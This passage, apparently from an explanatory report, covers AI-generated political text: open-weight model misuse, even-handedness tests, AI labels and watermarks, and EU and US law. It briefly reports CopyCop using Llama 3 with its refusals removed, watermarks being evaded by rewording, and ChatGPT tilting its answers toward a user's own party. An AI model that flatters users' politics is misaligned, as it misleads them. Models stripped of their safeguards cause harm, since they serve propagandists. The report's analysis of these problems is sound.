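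None of this works on a model that the operator has downloaded. Four of the eight models in the table above belong to open-weight families (Kimi, DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral), and the most compliant of these, Ministral, is small enough to run on a home computer. Meta can forbid disinformation in Llama's terms but can't see who ignores them, and CopyCop reportedly used versions of Llama 3 with the refusals removed. Company safeguards may still push operators towards weaker models, which tend to follow instructions less well and need more checking, but this benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve.

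### Serving both sides equally

A company whose model writes for partisans may also favour one side. Anthropic tests for this by giving Claude matched requests from opposite political positions and comparing the answers. A model that defended one side at length and gave the other a single sentence would score poorly. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. By October, the newer Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all scored 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

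The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, also ran its own small test, sending 36 pairs of mirrored requests to Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A judge model from another company rated the two models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. The site found stronger signs of uneven treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so the test can't confirm the 99%.

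OpenAI also has a political bias evaluation, but published no scores for its current models in its 2026 election statement. Bernard reports that the company found GPT-5 less biased than earlier models, but with room for improvement. Neither company's test would necessarily detect the small shifts towards a user's own party that the Princeton researchers found in ChatGPT's answers, because those shifts depend on what ChatGPT has stored about the user.

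Both companies count a refusal to discuss a political topic against the model. Bernard doubts that refusing is a sign of bias, and it certainly isn't if a model refuses both sides equally. A model that declined every partisan request would have a perfect integrity score on InfoOps Bench but a poor score for even-handedness. One that wrote equally shameless propaganda for both parties could do well on even-handedness, because equal treatment does more to keep either party from gaining an advantage than to protect readers from slanted text.

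### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

Labels are an alternative to refusal, since the text can circulate and readers can make up their own minds. But people don't seem to discount an argument when told that a machine wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a machine-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

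The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average. The label made no detectable difference, although almost 95% of those given one believed it. Participants who knew that an AI wrote the message were also no less willing to share it. This is reasonable if they were judging the arguments, which were the same in every version.

Labels have more effect on news. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested them on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, but a "false" label had three times the effect. The "AI-generated" label reduced trust even in headlines that were true or written by humans. An honest newsroom that labels its summaries would therefore lose some trust, which a propagandist could avoid by leaving the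 label off.

A label that names the slant might be more effective, since warnings that ChatGPT was biased against people's own party made it less persuasive. But choosing who applies the label would be difficult. AllSides and its competitors can disagree about whether an outlet leans left, and nobody has to accept their ratings. A government that required such labels would have to decide officially which arguments were partisan.

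Developers can also mark text by making a model slightly prefer certain words, in a pattern that a detector recognises but readers don't notice. Google's SynthID does this. Rewording the article with another model can remove the pattern, and someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. These detectors are therefore better at confirming that a cooperating company's model wrote a text than at showing that a person did.

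### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This includes a machine-written article about an emissions pledge. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large firms.

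The rule has a wide exception for text that a person has reviewed or that has gone through editorial control, provided someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A partisan magazine could publish the pipeline's right-leaning perspective without a label once an editor had checked it. A European newspaper would have to label a feature like the *Los Angeles Times*' Insights, which no editor read before publication. The rule does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

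This exception protects press freedom, and it makes sense if the concern is unchecked text. It does little about slant, because an editor may approve an article precisely because it is slanted. The labelling duty applies to the publisher whichever model wrote the text, including an open-weight one, but an operator that invents journalists is unlikely to label its articles honestly.

The AI Act also classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to influence how people vote and its output reaches voters directly. A chatbot that a party builds to win over voters would qualify, but software that plans a canvassing route would not. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, because its developer can say that influencing votes was never its purpose. Developers of high-risk systems must assess risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026,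 but negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2027.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, mainly governs how adverts are paid for and targeted, regardless of who or what wrote them. Political adverts must carry a label and show who paid for them. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people have supplied and explicitly agreed to share for that purpose, and may not profile them by political opinion or other sensitive traits. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political adverts in the three months before a vote. Unpaid opinions and ordinary editorial content are exempt.

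Storm-1516 pays websites and social media accounts to carry its stories. The regulation would cover such a payment for material aimed at a European election, if investigators could find it. The law has also hurt legitimate campaigns. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable, which left small parties with fewer ways to reach voters who had never heard of them.

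### What American law leaves alone

No U.S. federal law requires a label on machine-written political text. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. That September, the Federal Election Commission declined to write special rules for AI and said that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applies whatever the technology.

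OpenAI supports two bills in Congress. One would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates, and the other would give election offices voluntary guidelines. Bernard notes that neither seems to place any burden on the companies whose models produce the content. Neither bill would cover a slanted article that was accurate.

More than half of the states have laws on deceptive AI content in elections, but these mostly concern fake images, audio and video. California's law on bots is more relevant here. Since 2019, it has prohibited people from using an automated account to influence a vote while misleading Californians about whether the account is automated. The law would cover a large group of automated accounts posing as parents, but not a volunteer who pastes in a model's text.

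Broader laws face limits under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content after a challenge by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with a cloned voice. The judge ruled that one law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The other law restricted the content itself, and the judge ruled that it violated the First Amendment.

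Compulsory labels face a related constitutional objection. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Supreme Court overturned the fine in 1995, holding that the Constitution protects anonymous political leaflets. Disclosing that a model had helped with a leaflet would reveal less than a name, but courts would probably still ask the state to justify requiring it.

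The Court's reasoning protects one real person who prefers not to give her name. It is a weaker defence for an operator who pretends to be 500 people, and weaker still for a foreign government, since federal law already bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections. Laws against such conduct also apply whether a person or a model wrote the text. In September 2024, the Justice Department seized 32 web addresses from the Russian campaign Doppelganger without needing to establish which model, if any, had written the articles. But a campaign can buy new web addresses cheaply, and CopyCop kept growing after it was exposed.
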